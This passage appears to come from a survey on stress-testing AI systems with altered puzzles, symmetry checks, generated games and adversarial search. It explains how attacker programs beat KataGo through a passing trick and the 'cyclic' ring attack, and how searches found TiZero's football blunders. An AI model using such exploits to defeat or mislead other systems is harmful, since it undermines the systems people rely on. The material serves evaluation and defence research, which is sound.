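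Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, and if each purple one meets a yellow one, they all turn maroon. The old argument doesn't help here, since it can only prove that something is impossible. OpenAI's o1 used it anyway and answered yes because the argument didn't rule out an all-maroon island. The answer is correct but the reasoning is flawed, since an outcome can be impossible even if this argument doesn't rule it out.

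Marking only final answers would miss some cases where a model wrongly carries over material from the original puzzle. Malek and colleagues read o1's solutions to the 97 unpuzzles and found this error in 38. Six of those 38 still had the right answer, as did 13 of the 76 GPT-4o solutions with the error.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applies the same idea to competition mathematics, editing problems so that the original method no longer works. These edits take more skill than swapping numbers, because the tester has to understand the solution well enough to break it. They are also more likely to remain useful, since a system can't pass by learning the method more thoroughly and must instead detect that it doesn't apply.

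### Symmetries

Sometimes a tester knows that two answers should match without knowing the right answer. If every piece on a chessboard moves to its mirror-image square, the position is worth as much as before, as long as neither side can still castle. If the colours swap, White's advantage becomes Black's. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, and it works even for positions that nobody has analysed.

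In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. They counted two evaluations as consistent if the scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight or bishop. For their hardest test, they took 500 positions without pawns and rotated the board by 180 degrees. They excluded pawns because pawns move in only one direction, while every other piece moves the same way after the rotation.

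No model evaluated more than 10.6% of the rotated pairs consistently, and GPT-5.1 did so for 14 of 500. But when Hu and colleagues described a position in ordinary sentences instead of standard chess notation, GPT-5.1 was consistent for 97.4% of pairs. When they mirrored the board from left to right, it was consistent for 73.2%.

Judging by their explanations, the models often misread the rotated board before they started to evaluate it. They declined to score the rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 818 of those refusals, they wrote that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. Standard notation lists Black's side of the board first, and after a rotation the white pieces are often on that side.

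The exact numbers are only a rough guide. Five of the six models answered without reasoning, each position got only one try, and removing the pawns from randomly played games left some strange positions. In 223 of the 500 pairs, one side could castle before the rotation but not afterwards, so those positions were only nearly equivalent. However, Hu and colleagues checked that Stockfish, a strong chess program, gave similar scores to both halves of every pair. This check was necessary because even Stockfish can score equivalent positions differently when it doesn't search deeply enough.

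The models were current in late November 2025 and are now a year old. Repeating the rotation test on today's models with reasoning switched on would be inexpensive. The new test should also measure accuracy, because a system that rated every position as equal would pass every symmetry test.

### Larger versions

Enlarging a task can show whether a system has a general method or only knows the small cases. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, used games in which one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the number where they meet is what the column player pays the row player. For example:

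| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 1 |

If the row player always picks Top, the column player will pick Right, so the best plan is to mix the choices unpredictably. Let *p* be the probability of picking Top. The row player can't be exploited if both columns give the same average payment, so 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = −*p* + (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 3/7. In the same way, the column player should pick Left with probability 2/7.

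A model passed if its two plans were close enough to this balance. Nie and colleagues calculated the payment when one player switches to the best reply to the other's plan, then the payment when only the other player switches. The difference between these payments is zero at the balance point. They divided it by twice the range of the numbers in the table and required a result below 0.1. In the example, two players who choose at random with equal chances would score exactly 0.1 and fail.

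Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did perfectly on textbook games with names. On random tables without names, it succeeded in 34% of two-by-two games, 18% of three-by-three games and 2% of five-by-five games, even counting only the best of its four tries at each game. Picking the row and column with the least bad worst case would have succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28% of games, respectively.

They then trained the model on correct solutions to games of the two smallest sizes. Its success rate on games with five rows and columns rose to 61%, so some of what it learned carried over to larger games. But with 12 rows and columns, its success rate was only 7%. To find out whether the size of the table was the problem, they hid small games inside large ones by adding rows and columns that a sensible player would never choose. The trained model solved 95% of these. The difficulty therefore came from having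 more choices that matter, not just from a larger table.

That control is worth copying, because a single slip can make a system fail at a large task. A system that makes an error on one step in a thousand completes 100 steps without error about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. A tester can make almost any system fail by adding steps, but all those failures belong to the same class.

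Results from much stronger models than Qwen3.5-9B show how quickly the limit can move. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models from April 2026 each tried 200 puzzles from three sets of hard grid puzzles, including a very difficult kind of sudoku, and solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved the hard puzzles of one type, called Snowflake, almost every time and in under a minute. They still failed on many of the others, often because of output limits or formatting errors. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of its allowed output on 14 of the 50 sudokus, and each model returned 16 to 18 badly formed grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30.

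### A worked example: the river crossing

A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. Without him there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings.

Models from the time of GPT-4o sometimes gave absurd answers to simplified versions of known puzzles. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a puzzle in which a farmer has two chickens and a boat with room for all of them. Some models planned five crossings. When a user told GPT-4o that the farmer didn't need to cross the river at all, it proposed nine crossings.

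To write new versions, a tester needs to know the right answers, and this puzzle is small enough to search completely. The farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage can each be on either bank, which makes 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. In six of them something gets eaten, so ten are left. The tester starts with everyone on the near bank and lists every safe arrangement one crossing away, then every new one that is one crossing from those, and so on until everyone is on the far bank. For the original puzzle, the lists contain 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 arrangements, counting the start. Everyone is first on the far bank after seven crossings, so no shorter solution exists. A program that finds correct answers in this way is called a *solver*.

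The same search gives the answers for five variants. In each of them, anything not mentioned stays as it was.

| Variant | Fewest crossings | Is the memorised answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| The boat holds the farmer and two of the others | 3 | No |
| Only the goat has to get to the other side | 1 | No |
| The wolf eats cabbages but not goats | 7 | The number is right, but the usual moves fail |
| The wolf eats both goats and cabbages | Impossible | No |
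| The farmer also has a sack of salt, which nobody eats | 9 | No |

With the larger boat, the farmer can take the wolf and the cabbage over, come back alone and fetch the goat. If only the goat has to cross, he takes it over and is finished, because the wolf won't eat the cabbage.

When the wolf eats cabbages but not goats, the cabbage takes over the goat's role, so the farmer has to take it across first and bring it back halfway through. A system that recites the famous solution will start with the goat and leave the wolf alone with the cabbage. Both versions take seven crossings, so the tester has to ask for the moves as well as the number to catch this mistake.

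If the wolf eats the cabbage as well as the goat, the puzzle has no solution, because any first crossing leaves something behind with an animal that will eat it. This variant tests whether a system will say so. Since a small change can make a puzzle unsolvable, testers should run a solver before they blame the system. Critics of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of reasoning models, pointed out that some of its river puzzles were unsolvable.

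The sack of salt doubles the number of arrangements to 32, of which 20 are safe. As one might expect, it adds two crossings, for a total of nine. The farmer takes the goat over and returns, takes the salt over and returns, takes the wolf over and brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over and returns, and then takes the goat over again. Seven crossings wouldn't be enough. They would give him only four trips out for four things, so he could never bring anything back. But the goat has to go first, and he would then have to leave it with either the wolf or the cabbage.

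A tester should also include a version that changes nothing important, such as one in which everyone starts on the far bank and has to cross back. The answer is still seven. If a system fails on this version too, its mistakes on the other variants may have little to do with the changes.

### Telling recall from reasoning

A system that gets a variant wrong may be remembering the original, or it may be unable to solve problems of that kind at all. Testing it on both versions helps distinguish these possibilities. If it solves the original and then gives the same answer, "seven", when the boat holds two passengers, it is probably recalling the original. If it answers "four", it has probably made some other mistake. It therefore helps to choose variants whose correct answer differs from the original's.

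Retelling the variant in a new setting gives better evidence. The larger-boat version could become a story about a courier, a lift and three chemicals that react with each other. If a system says "three" for the chemicals and "seven" for the farmer, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar story got in the way. Malek and colleagues' 64 retold puzzles allow this comparison for each model:

| Model | Original | Difficulty removed | Difficulty removed and retold |
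|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Retelling the puzzles raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points, so much of its trouble came from the familiar wording. For o3 the difference was only 5 points, but it still got a fifth of the retold puzzles wrong, and memory of the famous text doesn't explain those errors well.

A more direct check is to test whether the system has memorised the original. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model knew a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version. If memorised riddles were just easier, the models should have done better on both. This check can miss some memorisation, though, because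 a model may remember a riddle's answer without being able to recite its text.

With enough pairs, a tester can also work out whether a change made any difference overall. Only pairs in which the system got one version right and the other wrong help with this. Suppose 15 of 50 pairs are like this, and in 12 of them the system got the original right. If the change had no effect, each of the 15 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only about 3.5% of the time. But a system that has improved enough to fail on only two or three of the 50 variants can't produce evidence this strong, even if recall caused every failure. The tester then needs many more pairs, and writing them by hand soon becomes the slowest part of the work.

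## Generating new games and puzzles by program

A program can write variants much faster than a person, and it can check each one as it goes. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Write the rules in a form that a computer can run.
2. Change them, either at random or with a language model.
3. Discard results that are broken or trivial.
4. Solve the rest, or have programs and people play them.
5. Measure how much each one differs from existing games.
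6. Set the difficulty.
7. Keep some of the tasks private, and preferably some of the rules too.

A program can easily change a puzzle's rules, but the result may not be a new problem. Suppose a program takes the river-crossing puzzle, in which the boat holds the farmer and one passenger, and decides at random which passengers can't be left together. Three passengers make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 sets of rules. In four of these sets, at most one pair conflicts, and the farmer can ferry everyone over in five crossings without bringing anything back. In three more, two pairs conflict, which is the original puzzle with the roles swapped. In the last, every pair conflicts and the puzzle is impossible. Some of these are useful for testing recall, but none is a new problem. Four passengers allow 64 sets of rules, but only 11 differ in more than which passenger plays which role.

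### Evolving board games

A *game-description language* is a small programming language for writing the rules of games. One of the largest, Ludii, covers more than 1,000 board games from around the world. Each game is written as nested brackets containing words that players would recognise, such as "piece", "hop" and "slide". For example, `(board (square 10))` means a board of ten by ten squares. Because all the games use the same vocabulary, a program can move a rule from one game to another and play the result immediately. *Ludax* (2025) presents a similar language that runs on graphics processors.

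In *GAVEL*, Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) used Ludii to evolve new games. They cut each bracketed phrase in turn out of 574 existing games and trained a language model to fill the gap using the text on either side. Then they started with 14 games the model hadn't seen, cut phrases out, and let the model write replacements. With a familiar game, the model might have restored the missing phrase exactly, leaving the game unchanged.

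The program kept its results in a grid of 1,600 cells. Ludii describes games by hundreds of features, such as whether both players have the same pieces and how captures work. The program condensed these features into two numbers, which determined each game's cell. It kept a new game only if that cell was empty or the new game scored higher than the one already there. An unusual game could therefore stay in the grid even if games of a common type scored higher.

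To score a game, the program ran a series of tests, starting with those that needed the least computation. It rejected games that wouldn't run or had no legal moves. It then played each remaining game 100 times with random moves, and rejected it if one player won far more often or if players seldom had a choice of moves. Finally, search programs played ten games against each other and ten against a random player. This produced six scores between 0 and 1, including how evenly the wins were split, how rarely the game was drawn, and how often the search program beat the random player. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the six, so one low score reduced it sharply. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.85 but the harmonic mean is 0.4.

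Each run made 4,500 attempts over about two days. On average, 118 cells held a game that met the minimum standards, and 27 of those cells had no Ludii game. When Todd and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for 4,500 changes and kept the best game in each cell, they filled 85 cells, including 17 with no Ludii game. YavaGo, one of the more interesting results, adds the capturing rule of Go to a game in which five pieces in a row win but four in a row lose.

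The method is good at producing variety, but its scoring favours games worth playing, which aren't necessarily games that AI systems play badly. It also excluded some promising games because the program counted any game longer than 50 moves per player as a draw. People who knew Ludii well still had to pick out the interesting results.

### Puzzles with automatic checking

Puzzles are usually easier to generate than games because they need no opponent and a program can often check the answer. *RLVE* (2025) describes a puzzle generator as a question template, a program that fills it in, a program that checks the answer, and a number that sets the difficulty.

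*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 of these generators. One makes puzzles about an island of sages, who always tell the truth, and fools, who always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Riley is a fool, and Riley says that at least one of the two is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool telling the truth, which is impossible. So Zoey is a fool and Riley is a sage. A program can find this answer by checking all four possibilities. It can also make the puzzle harder by adding islanders or more complicated statements, or rename the sages and fools without changing the logic.

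Each generator has an easy and a hard setting. These are some of them:

| Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word backwards | 3 to 10 letters | 5 to 20 letters |
| Rotate a square grid of numbers | 2 to 10 rows | 25 to 50 rows |
| Convert a number to another base | Up to 1,000, in bases 2 to 16 | 10,000 to 100,000, in bases 9 to 18 |

On the hard settings, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, scored 63.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.3%. From the easy settings to the hard ones, o3-mini's score fell 34 points on problems about networks and 26 on step-by-step procedures. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned solution templates rather than robust strategies. But length alone could explain much of the drop, because a longer task gives even a model that rarely errs more chances to make a mistake. A harder setting is more informative if it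 changes what the system has to do while keeping the amount of work about the same.

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 newer models on logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. The generator invents a set of facts, then writes clues that fit them. A solver searches for any other set of facts that fits all the clues, and the generator keeps the puzzle only if there is none. It also removes each clue in turn and checks that a second solution appears, so every clue is necessary. To pass, a model had to get every fact right and take the action the documents called for. In some versions, it also had to work out what the question was.

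GPT-6 Astra passed 80% of the tests and GPT-6 Sol 74%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 40%, although it was second-best at recovering the individual facts. Strong models still fail on automatically generated puzzles, but nobody measured how well people do on them. Each puzzle is proven to have one solution, so it is solvable in principle, but it could still be hard for a person.

### Games written by language models

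Language models can write new games in an ordinary programming language instead of a special language for rules. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, at a cost of $1,162. They removed games that crashed, ran too long or needed too much computing power. For each remaining game, they trained a program by self-play and saved copies at four stages. They kept a game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time, and they used the losing copy as the test opponent so that a good player should be able to win. This left 126 games, at about $9 each.

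Each pair of copies played only six matches, which may be too few. Two equally good players will split six matches 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time, so games of pure luck could have passed the check. There probably weren't many, because a language model would win about half of its matches in such games, and GPT-4o won only 9% overall. The best model in the test, o1 itself, won 36%, so it could write games that it couldn't play well. Verma and colleagues tried ten of the games to check the code but didn't measure how often people could beat the opponents.

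*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on simplified versions of 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each version, and a person played it and asked for corrections until it worked properly. The whole process took about half an hour per game.

They then recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes. Seven models played all 100 games for the same amount of game time, through a harness that paused the game every second so that they could choose their moves. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply, and it counts a score of zero as 1%. A model that matched people on half the games and scored zero on the rest would get 10%. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games, and typically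 reached 10% to 30% of the human score on the others.

Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on games that required little timing. But those models are about a year old, so the scores don't show how current ones would do. The games also resemble popular ones that were probably described in the models' training data. To make the games less like the popular ones, Ying and colleagues asked two players to suggest new rules for 30 of them. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. One player suggested letting the cat leave the platform to chase the mouse, but limiting its vision. The models weren't tested on these variants.

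Making such variants has become very cheap. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PLAYTRAIN*, made four with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Original game | Change | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Three balls at once and smaller bricks | 2.3 minutes | $0.07 |
| Qbert | A flat, much larger map | 5.5 minutes | $0.14 |
| Flappy Bird | The bird falls through a hoop instead of flying through gaps | 7.5 minutes | $0.16 |
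| Frostbite | A jungle instead of the Arctic, with the same rules | 10.9 minutes | $0.36 |

The variant that changed only the pictures was the most expensive. A script checks each game. For example, it plays the same moves twice to confirm that they have the same result, and checks that the picture changes and the points add up. It can't test whether a game is good, and Truong and colleagues say that people still have to play new games to find out.

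They also compared 20 people with programs that learned by trial and error on eight games. The people played each game for 100 seconds. On six of the games, at least one of two learning methods eventually reached the average human score, though in one case this took 81 million steps. Neither method reached it on the other two games.

They trained new programs from scratch for the variants, so the results don't show how a program trained on ordinary Breakout would perform with three balls. Testing that would be more useful to someone looking for out-of-distribution failures, and it would be easy to do with the same software.

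### A measure of novelty

Todd and colleagues judged novelty by the features of the rules, and Verma and colleagues used a program that detects plagiarised code. Neither method measures whether a player has to play differently. A solver can measure this more directly for games it can handle. It lists the positions in which the player to move can win both the original game and the variant. Novelty is the share of these positions in which no move that wins the original also wins the variant.

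Nim is a convenient example because its solution is simple. In the variant here, the player who takes the last object loses instead of winning.

With heaps of 1, 1 and 2, the right move in the normal game is to remove the heap of 2. The opponent then takes one of the two remaining objects, and the player takes the last. In the reversed version that move would lose, and the right move is to take one object from the heap of 2, leaving 1, 1 and 1. The players then take one each in turn, and the opponent has to take the last.

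From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, however, the right move in both versions is to leave 1, 4 and 5. The winning moves are the same in both versions whenever at least two heaps have more than one object. They differ only when exactly one heap does, because the player to move can then decide whether an odd or an even number of single objects will remain.

This makes it possible to count the positions. With three heaps of 0 to 7 objects, there are three choices for the large heap, six possible sizes for it, and four ways to fill the other two heaps with 0 or 1. That gives 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 positions in which the rule change affects the winning move, out of 444 in which the player can win both versions. With more or larger heaps, the share quickly becomes tiny:

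| Heaps | Positions winnable in both versions | Positions where the winning move differs | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heaps of 0 to 7 | 444 | 72 | 16% |
| Five heaps of 0 to 7 | 28,656 | 480 | 1.7% |
| Five heaps of 0 to 15 | 983,024 | 1,120 | 0.1% |

Random positions are therefore a poor test of whether a system has understood the new rule. If a tester draws 100 positions from the last row, there is about an 11% chance that at least one exposes the rule change.

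Playing whole games works much better. Each turn changes only one heap, so a game that starts with several large heaps must at some point have exactly one large heap. A system that plays normal Nim perfectly but ignores the new rule will make the right moves from a winning position until only one large heap is left. It will then make the wrong move and lose to any opponent who plays the reversed version well. Testers should therefore measure novelty on the positions that come up in real games as well as on random ones.

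The measure only works if the two games share the same positions, so it can't compare Breakout with Flappy Bird. For games too large to solve, it can only be estimated, using a strong search program. High novelty also doesn't mean that a variant is rare in the training data. Reversed Nim, for example, is well known, so a language model may remember how to play it.

### How generators go wrong

Some generated games look new but play like old ones. Todd and colleagues found that their model often added rules that never came into play, such as giving players dice they had no reason to roll. Other similarities are harder to spot. Suppose two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is Tic-Tac-Toe played on a square of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. A program that compares code would probably rate the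 two games as quite different. A disguised game can still help testers tell recall from reasoning, but a tester who counts it as new will overestimate how varied the tests are.

Other games are too hard or confusing for people. The checks in *GAVEL* can show that neither side has a large advantage, but not that a person could understand the rules. Rotating a grid of 2,500 numbers without a mistake is tedious for almost anyone. A system's failure on such a task may still be worth recording, but it doesn't show that the system fails at something people find easy. Testers can address this by having people try the games under the same conditions as the AI systems. Ying and colleagues also asked their players to rate each game, and the ratings averaged 52 out of 100 for fun and 59 for difficulty.

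A language model's weaknesses also limit the games it writes. When Verma and colleagues repeated their procedure with GPT-4o instead of o1, only 10 of its 1,000 games passed the checks, and 8 of those were nearly identical to Tic-Tac-Toe. Even o1's games became less varied once the broken ones were removed. Combat games fell from 31% of the total to 9%, while number games rose from 20% to 37%, probably because number games are easier to program correctly. If a model has trouble programming a certain kind of rule, it may also have trouble playing by it, and the checks then remove the games that would have exposed this. Using several models to write the games should help, as should taking rule changes from people or making some at random.

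Finally, a public generator can become a source of training data. Reasoning Gym was built for training as well as testing. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) lists 40 of its tasks selected for experiments. They include shift ciphers, sorting words and reversing the order of words, the kinds of task McCoy and colleagues used to find failures in earlier models. New random numbers don't prevent this, because a company can generate as many examples as it wants. Eisner gives the same warning about *EnigmaForge*.

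Training on a generator's tasks can also improve a model at other tasks. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on step-by-step procedures, its algebra score rose from 24% to 53%, even though it hadn't practised algebra. A higher score on a public generator may therefore come from broad improvement or only from practice on those tasks. To find out which, a tester needs tasks from a generator the company hasn't seen.

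Ying and colleagues have released only 10% of their games for this reason. But when a tester runs even private tasks on a company's models, the tasks reach the company's servers, and the company might keep them. At PlayTrain's prices, a tester can afford to use each new set of rules once and then replace it.

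## Searching for the weaknesses of one particular system

In a search, the tester uses each of the system's answers to choose the next task, whereas a generator usually produces tasks without using the answers. People search by hand when they reword a question until a model gets it wrong, and a program can do much the same millions of times.

Suppose a system fails only when a task combines three unusual features, each of which appears in one random task out of 20. A tester who draws tasks at random will need about 8,000 tries to see a failure. But the system's confidence in its answer may drop slightly whenever one of the features is present. A tester who can see these drops can find one feature, keep it in the task, and then look for the next. That should take about 20 tries per feature, or 60 in total. If the system's confidence doesn't drop until all three features are present, though,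 this method is no faster than drawing tasks at random.

A search can show that a weakness exists, what it looks like and how much effort it took to find, but like other kinds of adversarial selection, it can't measure the system's failure rate.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Like the AlphaZero-style program for Nim, KataGo combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

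By 2022, the Go program KataGo had learned from more than 56 million games against itself, and professionals and enthusiasts had used it for about three years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) then trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. As far as they know, nobody had previously exploited the weaknesses the attacker found.

The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games and so kept the same weaknesses. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required Wang and colleagues to be able to run the network on any position, but not to see the numbers inside it.

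An untrained attacker would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions. Whenever it won more than half of its games, they moved it to a stronger version. Later they also let KataGo search more, up to 131,072 steps per move.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, passed when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The attacker then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of its games this way, although KataGo's network estimated its own chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its final move. The trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues also added a rule that keeps KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another attacker against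 the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### The ring attack

This attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and closes in until it can capture all of it. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

KataGo could escape, for example by capturing the small group in the middle, but it usually plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In most of the sample games on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won by more than 100 points.

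The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games at a million steps per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Searching ten million steps would take over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues also looked at ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake with 1,600 steps. With 500,000 steps, it found the right move in eight.

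The attacker is generally a poor Go player, and even amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method by studying its games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

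Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo itself. But once someone had found the weakness, a person could exploit it without any computing.

### Three attempts to defend Go programs

A Go program should be easier to defend than most AI systems. Its opponent can only place a stone or pass, the program already plays far better than people, and the ring attack is simple enough to explain to a beginner. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

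KataGo's developer, David Wu, was already using one of them. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, 0.08% at first, had started from hand-built positions that show the ring attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a version from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without using any search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues trained new ring attackers against versions from December 2023 and May 2024, and both versions lost most of their games at 4,096 steps.

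They found another weakness in the December 2023 version. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and a group of the attacker's stones that had been as good as captured survives. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

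For another defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between defending and attacking for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo further, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker won 42% of its games against it when KataGo searched 65,536 steps, 59% at 4,096 steps and 90% when KataGo searched less than that. Counting all the attackers it was built on, the ninth attacker had used 26% as much computing as the final KataGo.

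The remaining defence was to use a different kind of network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail when the group forms a ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board. It won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 steps.

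Tseng and colleagues give these results for the ring attackers trained against each program:

| Program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 steps | Attacker's wins at 65,536 steps | Attacker's computing as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
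| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The top row has 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took more computing. The 467% is so high because the vision transformer was a small project and its attacker started from the original attacker. The extra training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the vision transformer itself.

All of these attackers make KataGo or its relative lose a ring of stones. The attacks differ mostly in the shape of the ring and of the stones inside it, and people find them about equally easy to defend against. The defended programs apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what the rings have in common. Since the weakness also appears in a different kind of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play and the positions it leaves out.

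The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained on, and new attacks that work against deep search took more computing to train. Against the 2022 program, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 search steps after about 750 GPU-days of training. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the nine-round program for about 1,400 GPU-days, and it won only 4% at 4,096 steps. At 512 steps, however, it won 81%, with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program.

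This protection also made the nine-round program weaker at ordinary Go, and it lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo of 2022. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many attacks it could learn from.

No published study seems to have retested the attack on Go programs from 2025 or 2026. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test them because their software would have needed more work to run them. It is therefore unknown whether the ring attack still works on the best current programs.

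### An archive of football situations

Wang and colleagues' attacker had to learn to play whole games. If a game can start from any position, a tester can instead search for single situations that a program handles badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applied this search to TiZero, which had learned to play an 11-a-side football video game over 45 days of large-scale training.

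Their method, MADRID, keeps an archive of starting situations, much as *GAVEL* keeps a grid of board games. Each situation consists of positions for the ball and 20 players. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. Every cell has room for one situation for each of 51 comparison teams, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. That makes 8,160 places to fill. After filling some of them at random, the program repeats four steps:

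1. Pick a stored situation and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
2. Let the comparison team play from there against TiZero.
3. Let TiZero play from the same place against a copy of itself.
4. Put the new situation in the archive if its place is empty or if it has a higher regret than the situation already there.

Regret is a measure of how much better the comparison team did than TiZero:

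regret = comparison team's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against itself

A team's result is 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. If the comparison team scores from a situation and TiZero doesn't, the regret is 1. If the comparison team scores and TiZero concedes, the regret is 2. Without this comparison, the search would fill up with situations in which no team could have scored, and those don't reveal any mistake by TiZero.

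In about 70% of the stored situations, the comparison team scored within 128 time steps, although a full match lasts 3,000. In random situations, chosen without a search, TiZero did slightly better than the comparison teams. Another version of the program kept an archive but generated each new situation from scratch instead of altering a stored one. It did almost as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind.

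TiZero's mistakes are easy to recognise. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and shot from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better position. It also ignored teammates with a better chance of scoring and had trouble stopping opponents who ran slowly. These are only five kinds of mistake, so thousands of stored situations may come from just a few kinds.

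Some of the stored situations may not be failures. The game is partly random, and the program repeated each match-up only four times. Suppose both teams have an even chance of scoring from some situation, and neither ever concedes. In one test out of 256, the comparison team will score all four times and TiZero will never score, which gives a regret of 1 by luck. A program that tries many situations and keeps those with the highest regret will keep some of these. A tester should therefore replay every stored situation before counting it as a failure.

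MADRID is simpler than training an attacker, because it only requires playing against the program, without running the program's network separately. But it places the players freely, so many of its situations might never arise in a match. The results show that TiZero can make mistakes with the ball almost anywhere on the pitch, but not how often it makes them in normal play. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, later used a similar archive to search for weaknesses in language models, including in question answering.

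### One language model questioning another

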